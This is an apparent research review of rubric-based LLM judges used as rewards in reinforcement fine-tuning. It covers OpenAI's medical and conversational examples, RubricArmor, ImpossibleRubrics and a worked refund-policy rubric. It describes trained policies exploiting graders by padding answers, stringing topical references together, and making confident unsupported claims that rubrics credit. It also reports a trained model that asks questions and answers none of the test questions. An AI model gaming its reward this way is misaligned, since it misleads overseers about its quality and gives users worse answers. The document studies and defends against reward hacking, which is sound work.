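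Padding should also raise scores less, because an answer can no longer collect points under several rules. However, none of the level descriptions mentions extra content, and the judge's input still doesn't include the one-phrase instruction. If the judge gave the padded aspirin answer the top level, the answer would lose less than 0.1 for its spelling. OpenAI reports that some verbosity returned.

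The longer prompt introduced new problems. It lists "acute" both as an example of a harmless modifier and as a critical word whose absence lowers the score by 0.05. In a worked example, "pancreatitis" scores 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", but the prompt's formula gives 0.793 with the penalty. The judge also has to estimate spelling similarity without running code. The prompt puts the similarity of "valproate" and "valproic acid" at 0.82, whereas the usual formula gives about 0.54. This difference changes the score by only 0.03, but a program could compute the similarity exactly.

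### What the medical scores show

OpenAI ran each model three times on the test questions and scored the answers with the second rubric.

| Model | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, untrained | 0.675, 0.676, 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o3, untrained | 0.649, 0.672, 0.714 | 0.678 |
| o4-mini, trained with the second rubric | 0.721, 0.713, 0.724 | 0.719 |

The gain of about five points was measured with the same judge and rubric used to train the policy, so some of it could come from exploitation. The trained model also averaged 1,820 tokens of reasoning before answering, compared with 424 for the untrained model.

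OpenAI presents a list of the trained model's mistakes and a histogram of its scores as further evidence, but both seem to come from the original word-matching program. One listed answer adds a cause to "acute rheumatic fever" and scores exactly 0.85, the program's score for an answer that contains all the reference words plus others. Several other scores run to many decimal places, although the second rubric specifies three. If so, exact matches with the reference fell from 24 to 20 out of 100 after training. The model could have given correct synonyms instead, but the histogram still would not support OpenAI's claim that the shift in scores reflects stronger medical reasoning.

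The notebook also doesn't show how much the new rubric reduced false positives. OpenAI changed the scoring rule, the level descriptions, the examples and the weight on wording together. It didn't publish the first policy's scores under the second rubric, and it used o3 instead of medical experts to check both rubrics. The smaller rise in reward under the second rubric is consistent with less exploitation, but the two rubrics use different scales.

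### A model that asks instead of answering

In its notebook on conversational reasoning, OpenAI trained o4-mini on 12 short health and fitness questions. The rubric rewarded replies that asked for missing information, prioritised the most useful questions and were concise. It did not weight the three criteria and included examples only for scores of 0 and 1.

The trained model answered none of the four test questions. One user asked whether a protein shake straight after exercise was necessary or a myth. The untrained model explained that total daily protein matters far more than timing, while the trained model asked five questions about the user's goals, workouts and diet. OpenAI presents this behaviour as the intended result and reports no scores from before or after training.

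The judge may have applied this rubric correctly, because no criterion required an answer. The rubric drew on a HealthBench criterion, but HealthBench normally scores a response on other criteria as well. The examples made the problem worse, because the one worth 1.0 only asked questions, while the one worth 0.0 gave a full answer and asked none. This pair could lead a judge to penalize answering. A third example that answered the question and also asked for one missing detail would have prevented this.

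Greenblatt's *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* (2025) describes a milder problem that an outside user saw when training o4-mini to write jokes on 300 topics related to AI. The reward multiplied a humour score by a relevance score from 1 to 10, with a penalty for length. The relevance prompt described only the two ends of the scale but explained at some length what made a joke specific to its topic.

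The resulting jokes were strings of topical references, such as a toaster's indictment and a "Kantian tribunal" in a graphics chip. Greenblatt didn't find them very funny and suspects they scored highly for relevance. The reward rose only slightly, and the run hadn't finished when he wrote about it, so this is weak evidence of exploitation. It does show that when scores are multiplied, a policy can still make up for a low score on one criterion with a higher score on another, unless the verdicts are yes or no. Raising relevance from 6 to 9 increases the product by half, as much as raising humour from 4 to 6.

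### How the published graders differ

The graders described so far cover most of the choices that a customer has to make.

| Grader | Wording | Score anchors | Granularity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample prompt | Vague in the middle | Three scores described | One score | None |
| First medical rubric | Specific, but rules overlap | None for the total | Five rules, one total | Unequal points, added up |
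| Second medical rubric | Specific, partly contradictory | Six levels, seven scored examples | One level and a spelling score | 90 and 10 percent |
| Follow-up questions | General | Examples of 0 and 1 | Three criteria, one score | None |
| Jokes (relevance part) | Detailed definition | Both ends described | One of two scores | Multiplied by humour |

All four OpenAI graders return one number, so a customer can't tell from the reward which requirement the judge credited. The medical prompts do ask for reasoning steps, but the prompt for follow-up questions tells the judge not to explain its score, which would make errors harder to trace.

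Scale AI publishes a sample rubric for a case about sales tax, with separate criteria for the court's decision, the statute, the central argument and the completeness of the answer. The wording is much more specific than "good legal reasoning", but some criteria still combine more than one requirement. One requires an answer to correctly apply both a section of the tax code and its definition of data processing services. A judge could give credit for both to an answer that only cites the section, which is the most common kind of mistake in the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues.

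### Other services and customers' results

Microsoft gives little advice on how to word a rubric. It recommends code graders over model graders when customers need deterministic scores, but a deterministic grader can also be exploitable. The word-matching program in OpenAI's medical example gives 0.85 to any answer that contains all the reference words, no matter how much else it contains.

Microsoft also advises customers to watch for a large gap between the rewards on training and validation data, which it treats as a sign of reward hacking. Such a gap could reveal a trick that works only on the training prompts. But the same grader scores both sets, so if it overrates padding on all prompts, both rewards will rise together. In the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's scores on test prompts kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked.

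Automatic stopping could have the same weakness. Bedrock detects when training has converged, according to HKU SPACE's walkthrough *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. If convergence means that the reward has levelled off, training could continue well past the point where the answers were best.

Customers' published results are more encouraging, but they measure the trained models' performance on their tasks, not how often a grader gave undeserved credit. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that SafetyKit, a content moderation company, raised its F1 score from 86 to 90 percent in production. Milo, a scheduling company, improved correctness by 25 points in complex situations, and Runloop improved code generation by 12 percent.

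Many of these tasks may not have depended on a written rubric. Runloop's graders, for example, checked code syntax. OpenAI says that programs usually grade tasks of this kind, and it recommends measures such as numeric accuracy for extracting facts from documents. Success on such tasks is poor evidence that a model judge could safely score the shop's replies.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't appear to have published false-positive rates for customers' rubrics. Reports of failed runs are rare, and customers have less reason to publicise failures, so the success stories are probably unrepresentative. The worked examples tend to compare a model before and after training, which doesn't separate the rubric's effect from that of training. According to its agenda, Microsoft's exercise *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* makes the same comparison, then invites users to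 change the training settings and run it again. A comparison of rubrics would keep those settings fixed. In OpenAI's medical example, that would mean training one policy on each rubric from the same starting model, then having doctors grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

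## Rewriting a rubric to lower false positives without making it brittle

Researchers have done more than the services to compare rubrics. Four papers rewrite a rubric, or test many versions of one, and measure the result. Only one measures something close to false positives, and none measures how often a judge using the rewritten rubric rejects good answers.

### Repairing a rubric with bad answers that pass it

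In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's weaknesses before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a language model writing a rubric for a prompt. An attacker model then writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but still fail the task. If the judge gives this answer full marks, another model, which sees the task and the answer but not the criteria, decides whether the claimed defect is real and serious. If so, a repair step makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect the defect. The judge then regrades the bad answer, which must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer model checks that the change doesn't exclude valid answers. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

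In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric checks the location too.

The researchers measured the effect on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric is right about a pair if the better answer scores higher, and a tie counts as half. The table gives the average over all nine sets and the results for two of them. Chat-Hard contains pairs that differ by a subtle departure from the instructions. The second row shows the results for a method that breaks coarse criteria into finer ones, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

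| How the rubric was written | Nine sets | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the prompt | 70.1% | 74.7% | 89.9% |
| Coarse criteria split into finer ones | 72.1% | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| RubricArmor, defects described but no bad answer written | 71.7% | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| RubricArmor, answers written without deliberate defects | 72.8% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| RubricArmor, complete | 77.1% | 78.7% | 91.6% |

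The third row covers repairs made by asking a model what might be wrong with the rubric. Fixing these imagined defects helped a little on average but made the rubric worse on Chat-Hard. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that such repairs penalise valid answers. Repairs worked much better when they started from a bad answer that the judge had actually accepted.

These figures don't separate false positives from false negatives. A rubric can get a pair wrong by crediting the worse answer or by refusing credit to the better one, so the seven-point gain may come from reducing either error or both. Only the reviewer protects against new false negatives, and it checks the revised criteria without seeing how the judge would grade a set of good answers.

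The repair condition can also leave a bad answer with most of the reward. RubricArmor makes the defect visible to the judge, but the answer has to fail only one criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met. On JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, repaired rubrics averaged 4.66 criteria (up from 4.36), so an answer that failed one would still earn almost 80 percent of the reward.

Training on the repaired rubrics still helped. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 real user prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 28.9 percent before training, 30.2 after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6 after training on the repaired ones. Repairing the rubrics helped Qwen3-4B much less, raising its win rate from 41.7 to 42.4 percent. GPT-4.1 judged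 these benchmarks, and it may share some biases with GPT-4.1-mini.

### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting false positives. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a few documents with a request for a conclusion they can't support. For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. A model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate, and an attacker writes an answer to score well on that rubric. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as an honest one.

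On the 150 tasks in the main comparison, attackers exploited between 8 and 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. One task required the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, which the documents did not contain. One criterion in the generated rubric was specific and easy to check, but it wrongly awarded full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

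Qin and colleagues also tried adding a general instruction to the rubric writer's prompt to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. On 45 difficult tasks, the share of exploited rubrics fell from 36 to 22 percent for Claude Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, and only without correcting for the three comparisons. They didn't check whether the more cautious rubrics also penalised correct answers to questions that do have an answer.

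Rubrics written from the certificates did far better on the same tasks, with no exploits in 45. They reward the required admissions and give zero for any unsupported claim. The comparison is partly circular, because the same certificate also determines whether an answer is dishonest. But it does show that knowing in advance which wrong claim an answer is likely to make helps a rubric writer.

Specific criteria can even help an attacker. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging was exploited on 64 percent of the 45 difficult tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a criterion such as "state the threshold" which false claim to supply. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models' rubrics, because the researchers chose these tasks after model-written rubrics had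 failed on them.

An attacker that reads the rubric is also a harsher test than early training. In a small experiment, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, no dishonest answer got the top score. A policy trained against the rubric for hundreds of steps would probably exploit it more than this model did, but less than an attacker that reads it.

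### Finding criteria by comparing answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric mostly needs to be right about the best answers. Suppose the starting policy's answers have a true quality rank between 0 and 1, and the judge gives each a possibly different rank $u$. Let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the judge places at $u$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. After ideal training, the average true rank is

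$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad \text{where } w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

The weight $w(u)$ rises steeply with $u$, so the answers the judge ranks highly count most. With $\beta = 0.2$, answers the judge ranks in the top tenth make up about 40 percent of what the trained policy writes, and those in the bottom half make up less than 8 percent. Errors among weak answers therefore matter little by the end of training, which supports the earlier suspicion that errors among the best answers do the most harm.

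Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then showed it two strong answers and asked for criteria that would separate them. Some versions repeated this step, each time with the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. On pairs of answers from a strong model, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3 percent of the time, and rubrics refined on four pairs agreed 49.2 percent of the time. Agreement could fall below half because they counted ties as errors, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties.

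They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions. Refining the rubrics on four varied pairs raised the model's win rate against a stronger version of itself from 21.7 to 34.4 percent, and its HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. This was deliberate and removes disagreement between writer and evaluator, but the win rates may be higher than an outside judge would give. In longer runs, quality still fell eventually, but later than with the original rubrics.

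Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to a human-written rubric during training. At each step, a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one and proposes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Its instructions are to look for criteria that separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system". One criterion it added was that an answer should avoid listing too much.

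| Training reward for Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-corrected one, so much of the apparent improvement seems to have come from longer answers. The added criteria raised both rates, but a fixed list of general criteria, which needs no comparisons during training, achieved most of the length-corrected gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 52.4 percent with human rubrics alone, 53.8 percent with the fixed list and up to 56.5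 percent with the added criteria. Rezaei and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates for the changed rubrics.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that both methods can miss a problem that every answer shares. If all of the shop's sampled replies omit the day 60 end of the credit offer, comparing them won't produce a criterion that checks for it, so someone has to derive that criterion from the refund policy.

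### Which rewrites have the most support

Most of these methods change several things at once. The table ranks six common rewrites by how directly anyone has tested them, not by the size of the effect.

| Rewrite | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joining decisive items | Changed alone in the ProRubric training runs, with better answers as a result | The judge credits a group that is only partly met |
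| Naming the exact claim | Helped some judges in tests on fixed answers; one kind of repair in RubricArmor | The named claim is wrong or too narrow |
| Adding criteria for what must be absent | One kind of repair in RubricArmor; a related reward for correct, necessary sentences helped in training | The judge must notice errors nobody listed |
| Adding a failure clause | Tested only together with other changes | One mistaken verdict wipes out a good answer |
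| Splitting compound criteria | Mixed results | Easy parts earn credit without the decisive one |
| Requiring an explicit statement | Common in practice, but tested only as part of larger changes | The judge refuses correct answers that imply the point |

Zhang and colleagues classified the changes GPT-4.1 made to their medical rubrics. The most common edit was requiring explicit statements, at 16.7 percent. Splitting a criterion made up 7.2 percent, adding penalties 6.6 percent, and broadening a criterion to accept other approaches 5.6 percent. These shares don't measure whether the edits helped. Comparing stronger answers led to more splitting, while comparing weaker answers led to more penalties and broadening.

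A rubric writer can sensibly decide for each criterion whether the answer must state the point or may imply it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, records this choice for every criterion. The shop might accept an implied refusal but require an explicit end date for the credit offer.

A criterion that names the exact claim includes whatever the judge needs to know to check it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a criterion *ungrounded* if it requires checking but supplies no answer key, accepted variants, tolerance or decision rule. One way to find such criteria is to imagine a judge that sees only the criterion and the answer being graded, as the judge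 in *Rubricon* (2026) does. That judge couldn't apply the shop's criterion "promises nothing that the policy rules out", because it wouldn't know the policy.

Splitting coarse criteria is popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the RubricArmor comparison, the method that splits them beat direct rubrics on average but did worse on four of the nine sets, including a nine-point drop on safety. A customer can test a split with a simple design from *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026). The customer replaces one criterion worth $P$ points with $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ each, leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged, and grades the same answers again. Any consistent change in scores then comes from the split.

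### Separate verdicts, joined by a formula

Joining criteria and splitting them can both produce false positives. When a judge gives a single verdict on a compound criterion, it may give credit to a response that meets only part of it, as in the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues. When the judge scores each part separately and the scores are added, a response can make up for failing the decisive part by earning points on the easy ones.

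One possible solution is to have the judge decide each part separately and let a formula combine the verdicts. The judge then never has to decide whether half a requirement is enough, and passing the easy parts can't make up for failing the decisive one. This doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every part, which a halo effect could cause, so each decisive part should probably be judged in a separate call.

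People already use such formulas. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of 123 financial questions, has a judge give yes/no verdicts on 701 items. The benchmark uses these verdicts to compute both a weighted score with partial credit and a strict score that counts a question as correct only if every item holds. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a formula to train models that answer questions about images. Its judge decides each criterion separately, and an answer earns weighted partial credit for the positive criteria it meets. If the judge confirms a "pitfall", a listed failure that the answer should avoid, the answer loses both this credit and the credit for a correct final answer.

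The shop needs to require certain statements in its reply as well as veto listed failures. A full test would train policies on identical criteria scored in three ways: by a plain sum, by group verdicts from the judge, and by separate verdicts combined with a formula. The ProRubric experiments compared the first two. Until someone tests the third, the argument for formulas rests mainly on arithmetic and on the kinds of mistakes judges make.

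### When a stricter rubric becomes brittle

A scorer with a low false-positive rate can still reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge of mathematical answers wrongly accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A specialised scoring model, tested on different data, accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. The signal $J$ is 0.50 for the first and 0.59 for the second, so the much stricter scorer gives only a slightly stronger signal. It might still be safer for training, but only if its rejections don't fall mainly on unusual solutions.

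Qin and colleagues checked whether their ordinary rubrics, written without the added caution, favoured needless refusals. They wrote 48 answerable questions, 36 of them made to look like traps, and had three models write rubrics for them. The correct answer scored above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer in all 144 cases. But the crude rubric that penalised hedging made no mistakes on these questions either. The check can catch a rubric that rewards refusal everywhere, but it can't detect moderate overcaution.

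Small differences in how a model writes a rubric can also change whether attackers can exploit it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics from the same prompt for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and on 27 tasks attackers exploited some of the six but not others. The rubrics could differ in content as well as wording, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase, but it does show that a test of one draft is little evidence about the next. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits that pass validation on one dataset can shift a judge's verdicts on another.

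Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their finished rubrics with five judges that had not been used in the repairs. The repaired rubrics beat the unrepaired ones for every judge on all three groups of tests, by 6.7 to 8.1 points on JudgeBench. The smallest gain was 0.7 points, for GPT-4o-mini on Chat-Hard. The researchers suggest that judges need less knowledge of their own when the criteria contain the necessary facts.

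The measured exploitation rate also depends on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates. The rate was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who measures false positives with a stronger model instead of staff could therefore get a very different figure by choosing another model.

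### Rewriting the refund rubric

The shop can now improve its weighted checklist, starting, as RubricArmor does, with bad replies that score well. The friendly reply that promises an exception next time earns 0.80. A friendly refusal that never mentions store credit earns 0.75, and an otherwise perfect reply with an invented phone number earns 1.00.

The next step is to decide which requirements a reply must meet, however good it is otherwise. If a customer asks for a refund on day 41, the reply must refuse it, offer store credit and not promise an exception. Other qualities are useful but secondary.

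The rewrite splits "Offers store credit for the full price" into two criteria, because an offer of credit helps the customer even if the reply leaves out the amount. It keeps "Gives the 30-day deadline as the reason" as one criterion, because mentioning the deadline without linking it to the refusal explains nothing. The new wording explicitly rules out such a mention. The refusal criterion now accepts an implied refusal. A new criterion covers invented details, and a program counts the words. The rewrite drops the criteria for the greeting and the closing offer of help, since a model can add both to any reply.

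| Symbol | Criterion: the reply … |
|---|---|
| $E$ | promises no refund and no exception to the policy, now or later |
| $I$ | gives no amount, date, rule or contact detail that is missing from the policy and the customer's message (a date worked out from them is fine) |
| $F$ | makes clear that the customer will not get the money back; offering credit instead of a refund counts, "I'll look into it" does not |
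| $C$ | offers store credit |
| $M$ | says that the credit covers the full price |
| $M$ | says that no refund is possible because the refund period has ended; mentioning 30 days without this connection does not count |
| $M$ | explains how to claim the credit, or links to the page that does |
| $M$ | states that the credit offer ends on day 60, or gives the correct date |
| $M$ | acknowledges the customer's disappointment |
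| $M$ | stays under 150 words (checked by a program) |

$E$, $I$, $F$ and $C$ are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $M$ is the number of minor criteria met, from 0 to 6. The reward is

$$R = E\,(0.5 + 0.5\,I)\,\bigl[\,0.15\,(F + C) + F\,C\,(0.4 + 0.05\,M)\,\bigr].$$

A forbidden promise reduces the reward to 0, and an invented detail halves it. The shop could also make invention a veto, but this criterion may be hard for a judge to apply to harmless phrases such as "I've added a note to your account". The term $0.15\,(F + C)$ gives a weak policy some reward for getting one of the two decisive statements right, and the minor criteria count only when both statements are present.

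The weights are illustrative. The next table gives the scores from a judge that makes no mistakes except reading the old refusal criterion literally in the third row.

| Reply | Weighted checklist | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blunt and correct | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| "Your return period closed eleven days ago, so what I can do today …" | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Perfect except for an invented phone number | 1.00 | 0.50 |
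| Friendly refusal that offers no credit | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Friendly, with a forbidden promise | 0.80 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.25 | 0 |

The new rubric wrongly penalizes some of the shop's good replies. If the judge wrongly fails a good reply on each of $E$, $F$ and $C$ 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 14 percent of good replies lose most of their reward. The figure would be about 40 percent if all ten criteria had to hold.

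This version works only for customers who write between day 31 and day 60. It would penalize a reply that correctly grants a refund on day 20. The shop should store the correct outcome for each message in its data file and insert it into the criteria through a template variable. Staff should check the stored outcomes, because a wrong entry would do the same damage as the "0.0%" in the ivermectin rubric.

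### Testing the new rubric before and after training

The shop needs to test the new rubric on labelled replies that it didn't use in the rewriting. Suppose staff collect 100 good replies and 100 poor ones, with two people labelling each reply and discussing any disagreement. The good replies should include implied refusals, very short replies and other unusual forms. The poor ones should include both obvious failures and near misses with one serious fault each. Even if the judge accepts none of the 100 poor replies, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3 percent.

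Staff then make superficially improved copies of some replies, and the shop measures the rise in score as described earlier. The shop should also include a few absurd answers, such as a lone punctuation mark. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o.

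To test whether paraphrasing a criterion flips verdicts, the shop writes two other versions of each criterion, and staff confirm that they mean the same. The judge grades every reply under each new version and twice under the original, because some verdicts change even when the wording doesn't. The shop then checks how many more verdicts change under a paraphrase than between the two original gradings, and whether these are mostly verdicts on good replies in unusual forms. A second judge from another company also grades the same replies, and the shop compares its verdicts with both the staff's labels and the first judge's verdicts.

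The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and a reply counts as accepted if it scores at least 0.7.

| Illustrative result | Weighted checklist | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Poor replies accepted | 31% | 6% |
| Good replies refused | 9% | 16% |
| Score rise from superficial additions, in standard deviations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Extra verdicts changed by a paraphrase | 3% | 5% |
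| Poor replies accepted by the second judge | 33% | 14% |

In this example $J$ rises from 0.60 to 0.78, but before training, the shop should read the 16 good replies that the judge rejected. If 11 of them offer credit without the word "refund", the refusal criterion needs another accepted variant. If the 16 have nothing in common, the errors are closer to noise, which training can tolerate better. The second judge's 14 percent suggests that some criterion depends on how the first judge reads it, and the separate verdicts would show which one. After any change, the shop needs fresh replies, because it has fitted the rubric to the old ones.

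Separate verdicts also make it possible to check each criterion. *Rubricon* subtracts a weaker model's pass rate from a stronger model's and uses the difference to select and prune criteria. The shop could compare good and poor replies in the same way. A minor criterion that both meet equally often adds little. But the shop should keep the ban on exceptions even if no current reply breaks it, because training may produce replies that break it.

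The last test comes after training, because none of the collected replies came from a policy that had learned to raise this score. At several checkpoints, staff grade a random sample of the policy's replies, mixed with replies from the untrained model, without knowing which is which. They also read the highest-scoring replies, where exploits are most likely to appear. If the judge's average score keeps rising after the staff's average stops rising, the shop should go back to the earlier checkpoint and add the bad replies to its test set before changing the rubric again.
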